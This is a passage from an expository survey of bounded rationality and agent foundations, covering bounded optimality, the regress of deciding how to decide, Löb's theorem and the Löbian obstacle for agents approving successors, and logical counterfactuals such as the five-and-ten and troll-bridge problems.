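Good's rule asks for the best deliberation in each case. Russell and Subramanian object that finding it may cost more than it saves, and that no program can be expected to find it every time. They propose judging the agent's program instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine has a higher expected payoff over the range of situations the agent will face. In symbols, it maximizes

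V(l, M, **E**)

over all programs l that the machine M can run, where **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each.

They contrast this with an agent that works out the ideal action but ignores how long this takes. A chess program of this kind would choose the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of these has the best expected results under tournament rules, so some program always meets their standard, even if nobody knows which one.

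Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for simple tasks such as sorting mail. Each letter has to go into the right bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several methods for reading the address, and the slower ones are more reliable. Suppose that the three available methods have these qualities and running times:

| Method | Quality | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 |
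| B | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 0.7 | 7 |

If the machine knows that it has eight seconds, it should run C alone. But suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. C alone then has an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, since it has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. Running A, then B, then C has an expected quality of 0.25, although C never finishes. The best method for a known deadline can therefore be a poor choice for an unknown one. Similarly, if the agent searching its plan for flaws might have to act at any moment, it may do better to start with quick, crude checks than with one thorough check that it may not complete.

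Under bounded optimality, if an agent has only one decision to make, the set **E** contains only the actual situation, and the plan is in fact sound, then the best program carries out the plan immediately without checking anything. It gets the full payoff without using any time to think. We would not call that program rational, because it was right by luck. To avoid this, **E** must include other situations that the designer cannot tell apart from the actual one, including some where the search halts. The search's code determines whether it halts, so those situations are possible only from the viewpoint of someone who has not done the computation, and the standard makes sense only if the designer is logically uncertain.

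### When thinking is part of the game

Game theory has usually ignored the resources that computation takes. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates the problem with a one-player game in which the player has to say whether a large number is prime. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in this game is to give the right answer, even if the player would have to buy a bigger computer to find it.

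Suppose a player is asked whether the number on Kosoy's license plate is prime. A right answer pays $10, a wrong one costs $10, and silence pays $1. A player who has only ruled out small divisors has a credence of about 0.24 that the number is prime, so answering "not prime" has an expected value of 0.76 × $10 − 0.24 × $10 = $5.20. Certainty would be worth $10, so the player should pay at most $4.80 to find out.

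In the theory that Halpern developed with Rafael Pass, each player chooses a program, and the payoff depends on both what the program does and the resources it uses. A game with such payoffs may have no equilibrium, though every ordinary finite game has one. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which randomizing carries a larger penalty than always playing the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move scores at least as well as any random mixture before the penalty, and its penalty is smaller, so neither player would randomize. But if both play fixed moves, at least one could do better by switching, so no equilibrium exists.

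The effort of computing can also make cooperation stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play a known number of rounds, standard game theory predicts that they will always defect, because both will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Yet people often cooperate until near the end. Taking advantage of the last round requires keeping count, and a player will not bother if the effort of counting outweighs the gain from a single defection. Halpern and Pass (2011) apply the same framework to decisions by a single agent in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, and use it to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence and tend to stick with what they already have.

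### Are people's shortcuts good policies?

Psychologists who practice resource-rational analysis, including Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, ask whether apparent errors of this kind are sensible uses of limited time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a well-known example in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 percent among those who saw a 10 and 45 percent among those who saw a 65.

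On the resource-rational account, people start from a number they have been shown and adjust it step by step. Suppose the starting number is 40 points off, each adjustment halves the error, and an adjustment is worth the effort only if it reduces the error by more than 4 points. The first three adjustments reduce the error by 20, 10 and 5 points. The fourth would reduce it by only 2.5, so it's sensible to stop after the third, with the estimate still off by 5 points in the direction of the starting number.

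A psychologist who can choose the costs freely could explain almost any answer this way. A better test is to change the costs and see whether behavior changes with them. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman reported two such experiments, in which people adjusted less when time cost more and adjusted more when errors cost more. These results support the account of why people stop adjusting, but they don't explain why people would start from a number on a wheel of fortune.

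Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, explain shortcuts without assuming that people weigh the costs of thinking at all. In their model, people can combine only a few facts at a time. Their example is a Mr. Green, who has a capital gain of $400,000 and must decide whether to take it this year or next. His income is $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year. He owes whichever is larger, an ordinary tax (30% of income plus 15% of the gain) or a minimum tax (25% of everything above $100,000):

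| | Tax this year | Tax next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells this year | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Sells next year | $30,000 | $125,000 | $155,000 |

Mr. Green has all the facts he needs, but hardly anyone could see the answer without working it out. He may notice that the ordinary rate on the gain is 15% in both years, conclude that the timing doesn't matter, and sell now, which would cost him $5,000.

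An agent following Good's advice would first judge whether a calculation was worth the effort. The agents in Akerlof and colleagues' model have no prior probabilities for making that judgment. In one version of the model, they accept a conclusion once few alternatives seem to fit, which leads to satisficing and systematic mistakes. The model may well describe people better than Good's rule does, but it is less useful for deciding how long an agent *should* think.

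### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. So if an agent should think about how long to think, it seems it should also think about how long to spend on that decision, and so on forever.

The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, offers a mathematical treatment of this regress. An agent can have either $100 or a prize that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Lipman builds up the agent's options in stages:

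1. At first the agent has two options, the $100 and the prize.
2. It could also investigate the number before choosing, so every procedure for doing that becomes an option. The agent may not know how long these procedures take or whether its calculator can handle them.
3. It could investigate the procedures, for example by buying a book of algorithms, so every way of doing that becomes an option too.

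Lipman asks whether this list ever becomes complete, so that it contains every way of investigating the options on it. It generally doesn't after any finite number of stages, or even after all of them together. A procedure that uses one computation from each finite stage in turn belongs to no finite stage, so it is missing from the combined list. One can add such procedures and continue through further stages, numbered with infinite ordinals. Lipman proves that if no single computation draws on too many stages, the list eventually stops growing. The agent can then take whichever option on it looks best without having left out any way of thinking about the choice.

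So an economist can, without contradiction, describe an agent as both limited in its reasoning and optimal in its choice of how to reason. The agent doesn't go through the stages itself, and the proof gives it no method for finding the best option. Lipman also takes the agent's initial opinions about the options as given, and calls their origin an important open problem.

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), Lipman avoids the regress differently, by inferring the agent's opinions from its choices. If someone prefers $100 to a box that holds $200 unless a certain digit of √2 is a 1, they must consider it possible that the digit is a 1. The probabilities only summarize what the agent does, so it makes no sense to ask how the agent calculated them. For the same reason, an agent that has yet to choose can't use them to decide.

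An agent can avoid the regress more simply by following a fixed policy without thinking about whether to follow it. For example, it might always run the flaw search for a million steps and then choose the better plan. Bounded optimality deals with the regress this way. Its standard applies to the whole program, including the part that decides when to stop, so the program need not justify each decision to stop.

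Choosing the policy also takes thought, but only once. If a designer spends 100 units of effort on a policy that improves each decision by 0.5 units, the gains equal the effort after 200 decisions. Evolution or training can also produce a good policy without anyone calculating that it is good. This reply is weaker for an agent that faces a single unusual decision and has no policy designed for it. Such an agent has to stop without having shown that it's the best place to stop, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the flaw search, a few lines of arithmetic identified a run worth 2.3.

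### Where the probabilities come from

That calculation needed two numbers that the theory of metareasoning does not provide: the credence of 0.30 in a flaw, and the share of that credence assigned to the flaw appearing in the next million steps. If the share is 10%, the run is worth nothing, because the safe plan would still be better even after a million steps without finding a flaw. The run is worth 2.3 if the share is half and 5.5 if it is 99%. Hay and colleagues likewise begin with a joint probability distribution over the payoffs and the results of every possible computation. Russell's Othello program took its distribution from statistics on earlier positions. This is possible for a game with millions of similar positions, but an agent has no such statistics for a plan unlike any other.

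These are credences about what unfinished computations will return, which logical induction is meant to supply. A logical inductor does not choose what to compute, so the two theories are complementary, but the inductor is too slow to simply combine them.

The agent rarely needs precise credences to decide whether to keep computing. If a million more steps cost 1, they are worth running whenever they have more than a 1 in 11 chance of finding a flaw. If the agent's credence that a flaw exists is 0.30, it only has to judge whether those steps would have more than about a 30% chance of finding the flaw if there is one.

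## Why does proof not let an agent trust its own future proofs?

An agent that runs out of time can leave its remaining plans to a later agent, either a successor it builds or itself after rewriting its own code. Suppose the successor carries out a plan only after it finds a proof in PA that the plan is safe, meaning that the flaw search for it never halts. The present agent also reasons in PA. It wants to approve the successor now, before it knows which plans the successor will consider or which proofs the successor will find. If the present agent had to work through each proof in advance, it would have no use for a successor.

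A short argument seems to be enough:

1. The successor carries out a plan only if PA proves that the plan is safe.
2. If PA proves that a plan is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every plan that the successor carries out is safe.

The agent can verify line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 applies the principle "if my system proves it, it is true", which logicians call soundness. Anyone who relies on PA seems to accept this principle already. But PA can prove line 2 for a particular plan only if it can prove outright that the plan is safe.

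### Löb's theorem

This limit comes from the answer to a question about self-reference. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to "PA does not prove this sentence". The logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to "PA proves this sentence". Martin Hugo Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves every such sentence, and his method gave a more general result.

Write □P for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is:

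*If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.*

Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H, so PA proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H.

The proof uses three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. A machine can check a proof in finitely many steps, and PA can reproduce the check.
- **D2.** PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Joining a proof of "if P then Q" to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
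- **D3.** PA proves □P → □□P. PA can carry out the reasoning behind D1.

It also uses a sentence L, built by Gödel's method, that amounts to "if PA proves this sentence, then P". Now assume that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of the following:

1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 by using D2 twice.
4. □L → □□L, by D3.
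5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □L, from line 7 by D1.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then pigs fly." Suppose that sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its "if" part, so pigs fly. We have shown that if the sentence is true, pigs fly, which is what the sentence claims. So it is true, and pigs fly. PA avoids this paradox because it has no formula for truth, by Tarski's theorem. But it does have a formula for provability, and the assumption □P → P lets the argument use provability in place of truth for one sentence, P.

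Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let P be the sentence 0 = 1. Since P is false, □P → P is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which is the claim that PA is consistent. If PA proved that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is.

*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives an even shorter proof that no consistent system of this kind can prove □P → P for every P. Take Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to "the system does not prove G", and suppose that the system proves □G → G. By the construction of G, it also proves □G → not G. Together these give "not □G", which is equivalent to G, so the system proves G. By D1 it then proves □G, which contradicts "not □G". This proof uses neither D2 nor D3.

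### Why the agent rejects its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to this kind of approval in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered agents that act only after proving that the action serves their goal, and asked whether such an agent would build another with the same rule. They called a design "tiling" if its agents approve successors much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

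Let S be the claim that the flaw search for some plan never halts. To approve the successor's handling of that plan, the agent must prove □S → S, meaning that if PA proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can prove S, in which case it could have approved the plan without the successor. So if PA cannot prove that a plan is safe, the agent cannot prove that a PA proof of the plan's safety would be correct. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

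The successor may still be safe. Suppose PA proved that a flaw search never halts, but the search did halt. PA would then also prove that it halts, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the successor never carries out a plan with a flaw that the search would find. This argument can be carried out within PA, so the agent lacks only the premise that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this premise if PA is consistent.

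As a result, the agent turns down successors that any designer would accept, including an exact copy of itself. For the same reason, if it plans to decide tomorrow by searching for a proof, it can't prove today that tomorrow's decision will be safe.

### Weaker and weaker successors

One way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. Let PA₀ be PA. Let PA₁ be PA plus every axiom of the form "if PA proves P, then P", let PA₂ add the same axioms for PA₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in PA₁ can approve a successor that reasons in PA, because line 2 of the approval argument is now an axiom.

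An agent that starts with PA₁₀ can begin a chain of ten successors, each with a weaker system than the one before. The last uses plain PA and can't approve another agent like itself. Starting with a higher number allows more successors, but their logic still gets weaker each time, even if the designer wants later agents to be more capable. This can affect their decisions. Suppose a plan is safe if and only if PA is consistent, so checking it for flaws means searching for a contradiction in PA. An agent with PA₁ can prove that the search never halts and carry out the plan, but its successor, which uses PA, can't.

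An infinite supply of systems does not remove the limit either. Suppose the first agent pools the axioms of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and all the rest. It can approve a successor that uses any one of them, so its designer does not have to choose the length of the chain, but the agent has to choose at the first handover. If it picks PA₅₀₀, at most 500 handovers remain. One could build stronger systems above the pooled one and number them with infinite ordinals, like the stages in Lipman's regress. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so any chain that steps down through these systems ends.

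Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described agents that can approve an endless line of successors without losing strength. They did this by changing both the logic and the condition under which an agent acts. They considered this only a partial answer to the underlying puzzle of how a rational agent could endorse its own way of reasoning.

Approving an endless chain of successors can also go wrong. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent whose goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Suppose the agent accepts whatever its later self will prove. It reasons that tomorrow's self will put off pressing the button only after proving that someone will eventually press it, so it can safely wait today. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox. In a descending chain, the last agent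 has no successor to leave the job to, so the weakening that makes such chains unattractive also prevents this mistake.

### When proofs have a maximum length

No real agent can search through proofs of every length, so an agent only needs to trust its successor's proofs up to some limit. For any one plan and any one limit, say a million characters, PA can prove "if the claim S has a proof within the limit, then S". There are finitely many texts within the limit. Either one of them is a proof of S, so PA proves S, or PA can verify that none is, so the conditional holds trivially. But this amounts to going through all of the successor's possible proofs in advance.

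There are faster methods than checking every text. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák studied a related claim, that PA cannot prove a contradiction in k or fewer characters. The length of PA's shortest proof of this claim is at most polynomial in k, far shorter than a check of every text, but it grows at least as fast as some fixed power of k. This suggests that an agent could approve a successor with a modest limit on the length of its proofs, though approval would take more work as the limit rises.

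What the agent would like is one short proof that covers every limit. Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, from 2016, rules that out for claims that PA cannot already prove. Let P(k) be a claim about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Suppose PA proves that, for all sufficiently large k,

if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then P(k).

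Then PA proves P(k) for all sufficiently large k. The theorem also has a constructive use. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. If k is large enough, the program cooperates with its own copy.

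### Logics without introspection

Löb's proof also works when □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". D1 then requires the agent to know every theorem of its logic, and D2 requires it to know the consequences of what it knows. D3 requires that whenever the agent knows something, it also knows that it knows it, which philosophers call positive introspection.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies Löb's theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief and finds that they fail for agents that can think about self-referential sentences. S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. This axiom satisfies the assumption of Löb's theorem for every sentence, so the agent would know every sentence, true or false.

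KD45, a standard logic of belief, allows false beliefs and requires only that the agent never believe a contradiction. Even this requirement is too strong. The statement that the agent does not believe 0 = 1 is a theorem of KD45, so the conditional "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is also a theorem. By D1 the agent believes this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it then believes 0 = 1.

Ahrenbach objects to defending these logics by excluding self-referential sentences, because people can reason about such sentences and game theorists already use one when they define common knowledge as "P holds, and everybody knows this very sentence". He gives up positive introspection instead and proposes two weaker rules. Under the stronger one, an agent believes P only if it does not believe that it fails to know P; under the other, only if it does not *know* that it fails to know P. His logics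 keep D1, D2 and the axiom that knowledge is true.

Dropping positive introspection stops Löb's proof at line 4, but it does not stop Halbach's short proof, which needs D1 and the truth of whatever □ covers. Ahrenbach keeps both for knowledge. The sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" then leads to a contradiction. If the agent knew it, it would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know it. This proves the sentence, and by D1 the agent knows it. Richard Montague published a general result of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge are therefore inconsistent for the self-referential agents he wants them to describe.

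The rules for belief avoid this contradiction because beliefs can be false, but they still don't let the agent trust its own reasoning. Suppose we add the axiom that the agent believes "if I believe P, then P" for every P. The axiom leads the agent to believe the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". By D1, the agent also believes that it believes the sentence, so it believes a contradiction. Dropping positive introspection therefore doesn't let an agent consistently believe that it is generally reliable.

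An agent that relies on proofs in PA could not drop D3, because D3 is a provable fact about PA. Ahrenbach intends his logics for people and other agents that deal with the outside world, and regards Critch's approach as the right one for agents that reason purely about mathematics. His diagnosis of the standard logics is more useful here than his replacement for them, because it shows that the difficulty extends beyond formal proof.

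### Relying on proofs without asserting that they are sound

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on an online forum, argues that the obstacle rests on a mistaken idea of trust. A formal system only manipulates symbols, and whether its theorems are true depends on what the symbols refer to. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason flawlessly from those rules and still be wrong about what its opponent can do. No proof inside the system can rule out such errors. According to the post, every agent that acts on its reasoning already assumes that its reasoning fits the world. It can extend this assumption to a successor's proofs without adding it as an axiom, and abandon it if experience provides evidence against it.

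In the comments, Abram Demski asked what such an agent would do differently. If its system is PA and its extra belief is "PA is sound", its full view is PA₁. It can then trust a successor that uses PA, but not one that shares its extra belief, so it still does not trust itself. If the belief is instead "PA together with this very belief is sound", the agent's view proves its own soundness and is inconsistent. If the belief plays no part in the agent's reasoning, the agent is the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and it will still refuse to build a copy of itself.

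The post's answer is that the successor's own beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in PA. This is right about proofs that the agent gets to see. A designer can build an agent that acts on any valid PA proof, whoever found it, and the agent doesn't have to prove that this rule is good. For the risky plan, the agent could let a faster machine search for a proof of safety and then check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because once the agent has a proof of S, it can prove S itself.

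To approve a successor that acts without reporting back, the agent needs a general reason to accept proofs that it will never see. A fixed rule for checking proofs does not provide that reason, nor does it let the agent judge by proof whether to replace the rule.

Halbach also discusses a related idea from philosophy, the implicit commitment thesis. On this view, accepting a theory commits a person to its soundness, even if the theory can't prove it. So it is reasonable for someone who accepts PA to move up to PA₁. But accepting PA₁ commits them to its soundness too, so the thesis leads them up the same series of systems that the successors moved down.

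### People manage without such proofs

People predict their own behavior well enough to make plans without proving theorems about their own reasoning. A person who puts off a decision until tomorrow expects to be about as sensible then as now. This suggests that the Löbian obstacle arises only for agents that act solely on proof, and that a machine could judge its later selves from experience, as people do.

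Software engineers also regularly prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for every program. An agent that wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one can prove that both return the same list. If its rule permits any rewrite that leaves its results unchanged, it could approve the new routine without judging whether its future proofs will be true. It could also restrict itself to successors that are easy to analyze.

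Defenders of the research reply that a self-improving agent might rewrite itself many times. If it made a billion changes, and each judgment that a change was safe had a one in a million chance of being wrong, it would make about a thousand mistakes. Human judgment is seldom even that reliable. Comparing old and new code also becomes harder once a successor designs further successors by methods the first agent does not understand. The first agent would then have to rely on a general argument that each agent in the line is safe because a safe agent approved it. That argument again assumes that the approvals are trustworthy.

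The reply gives a good reason to want very reliable approvals, but formal proof alone would not make them that reliable. A proof that a rewrite is safe is only as good as the description of the world it starts from, as the chess program shows, and nobody can expect such a description to be wrong less than once in a million cases. The appeal to ordinary self-prediction shows that Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from predicting itself, only from certifying by proof a successor that relies on the same proofs. It does not explain how much confidence an agent should have in its later judgment. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust*, he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

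## How can an agent compare options when its own choice is computable?

An agent that runs a fixed program on fixed inputs can reach only one decision, and anyone with the code could in principle work out which. Suppose the code of the agent with the risky plan leads it to drop the plan. Then "the agent carries out the plan" is logically false, even if the agent doesn't know that yet. To decide sensibly, the agent still has to compare what would happen if it carried out the plan with what would happen if it dropped it. The first of these conditionals is a counterpossible, meaning its "if" part is logically impossible.

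Ordinary logic doesn't help an agent evaluate counterpossibles. It counts "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so every conditional with a false "if" part is true. If the agent doesn't carry out the plan, then "if the agent carries out the plan, it gains 10" and "if the agent carries out the plan, it loses 20" are both true. An agent that relies on such conditionals can choose badly even if all its inferences are valid.

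### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whatever it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y."

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

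The rule looks safe, because the 10 is obviously worth more. But let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent's code supports the following argument:

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the search finds a proof, and the agent takes the 5.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
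4. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P. If the search runs long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, although P is true and the proof is valid. The agent also can't correct itself through experience, because it never takes the 10.

The agent's code favors the 5 in one respect, since any proof with x above y makes the agent take it. A fairer agent would look for the shortest proofs about either option and take the better one. It would take the 10 here, because the proof that the 10 pays 10 is very short. But if a complicated program paid out the same amounts, that proof would become much longer while the spurious one would not, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

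Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own choice doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can consider going right without contradiction, but it expects to do badly there because its circuits would be damaged. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right path itself. A person asked to imagine taking the $5 might also think "I'd have to be blind", but people still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't know how people manage this.

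A designer can avoid the problem by comparing two programs, one that takes the 5 and one that takes the 10, as in bounded optimality. The agent is only one of those programs, so it can't observe such a comparison. But it can avoid knowing its own choice too early. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes the chicken rule: if the agent ever proves that it won't take an option, it takes that option immediately. Taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false, so the agent can't prove what it will do unless its logic is inconsistent, and this blocks the spurious proof.

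### Bets that nobody settles

An agent with credences can compare its expected payoff given each act. But to find its credence in an outcome given an act, it has to divide by its credence that it will do the act. If it is certain that it won't, the result is 0/0. If it is almost certain, the result is a ratio of two tiny numbers. Suppose the agent has credence 0.0001 that it will take the $10 and get $10, and 0.0009 that it will take the $10 and get nothing. Its credence that it will take the $10 is then 0.001, and its expected payoff given that act is $1. Swapping the 0.0001 and the 0.0009 raises the expected payoff to $9, although this moves less than a thousandth of the agent's total credence.

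A logical inductor can go wrong in this way forever. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant described an agent that uses an inductor's prices to estimate the payoff it would get conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. The order of traders in the inductor's construction is arbitrary, so suppose one trader comes first and has most of the money. Every day this trader bets that the agent will get $5 if the agent takes the $5 bill and nothing if the agent takes the $10 bill. If a bet's condition fails, the bettors get their stakes back.

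With these prices, the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bet about the 5 is accurate and its bet about the 10 is void, so it can repeat both bets the next day. Other traders have too little money to change the price of the 10, and they can't earn more by betting on it because their bets are void too. The agent therefore takes the 5 every day. Its inductor still satisfies the logical induction criterion, since no trader can exploit a false price on a bet that is always void.

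### The price of exploring

The agent can fix this by exploring, which means occasionally taking an option it doesn't consider best. In one version, the agent takes an option whenever its credence that it will do so falls below a small number ε. The agent can't tell in advance on which days this will happen, just as it can't tell whether the program that halts if the agent's credence in halting is below p will halt. On some days it takes the 10, which settles the bets about that option. The rich trader then loses its money, and the agent learns to take the 10 on all but at most a fraction ε of days.

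If ε is 1%, exploring costs the agent up to 5 cents a day on average. That loss is small when the options are dollar bills, but the expected loss can be large when a plan could cause a disaster. An agent that explores with a 1% chance on each of 100 such decisions has a 63% chance of exploring at least once.

An agent that explores also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and won't hire anyone who would steal as a matter of policy. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But an applicant who concluded from it that stealing is profitable wouldn't be hired.

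In Garrabrant's numerical version, the agent each day gets the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by its own credence that it would take the 5. With ε at 1%, an agent that nearly always takes the 5 gets about $104 on a typical day, and one that nearly always takes the 10 gets about $11. But the credence is fixed before the agent acts, so taking the 10 always brings in $5 more than taking the 5 would have that day. The agent learns this by exploring, so it ends up nearly always taking the 10 and getting about $11 a day.

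This is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to turn down a separate small prize. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty when you choose, and decision theorists disagree about whether you should take the small prize.

### The troll bridge

The chicken rule and random exploration both make an agent act for reasons other than expected payoff. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which acting this way can lower the agent's payoff. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its own side. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

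In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each act leads to, and chooses the act with the best payoff it can prove. The argument runs as follows, all within PA:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing leads to something better than −10.
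3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also prove that the agent does cross, by tracing its run. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent doesn't cross. We would expect an agent that relies on proof not to cross, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But it is odd that the agent becomes certain the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

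The probabilistic version is more troubling. This agent is certain of whatever PA proves and otherwise maximizes its expected payoff, staying put in a tie. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its credence that it will cross is 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10. Then the agent is certain of this and prefers to stay, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this conditional into a proof that crossing leads to −10.

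An agent that assigns a 1% chance to its logic being inconsistent should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, but it values crossing at −10. It would stay put even if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

One reply is that the agent is reasonable not to cross, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing is safe, and only an inconsistent system could prove that. Demski answers with a comparison to chess, where a player should work out what a move leads to before judging it. It would be circular to reject a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate on the grounds that only a bad player would sacrifice the queen and a bad player would then bungle the checkmate. The logical agent is harder to fault because it cannot take a calculated risk, but the probabilistic agent could have weighed the odds and didn't.

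Another objection is that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does if it finds no proof. Demski replies that one can adjust the troll to match the code. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to agents that are not logically omniscient, since such an agent has proved only finitely many things by any given day. According to *Troll Bridge*, the argument still applies if the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. An exploring agent with a logical inductor might then cross safely for years, find the proof one day, and never cross again. The post omits the proof for that case, so the result is less secure than the other two.

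Dropping the chicken rule in response would be a mistake, because that would let the far more common spurious proofs back in. Ranking conditionals by the length of their proofs doesn't help either. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against that proposal using an earlier form of the problem, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5 and no troll.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) instead suggests that no procedure gives the one correct answer to "what if I crossed?", just as none gives the one correct prior probability. On this view, rationality requires only that an agent's answers be consistent with each other in certain ways. The agent may then prove "if I cross, I get −10" and still expect crossing to go well, so the proof no longer implies that it will stay. This blocks the argument, but an agent that can choose its own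 answers to "what if" questions could choose bad ones, and nothing yet ensures that it learns better ones.

### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid the question of what reward an untaken option would have given. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and sees a reward between 0 and 1 only for the option it takes. It considers many hypotheses, each an efficient program that, for each decision, recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also announces its own estimate of the reward it will get.

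Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the total of (reward − promise) over the tests must fall without limit.

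In the five-and-ten problem, suppose taking the 10 gives a reward of 1 and taking the 5 gives 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the 10 and promises 1. Whenever the agent tests it, the reward is as promised, so its record stays at zero. The agent can therefore reject it on only finitely many days, and after that the agent's estimate must be 1. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to get an average reward of 1, so it must take the 10 on all but a vanishing share of days. Garrabrant's rich trader could keep making a false claim about the 10 because nobody tested it. Here a hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends, and the agent can't keep rejecting the promise without trying that option.

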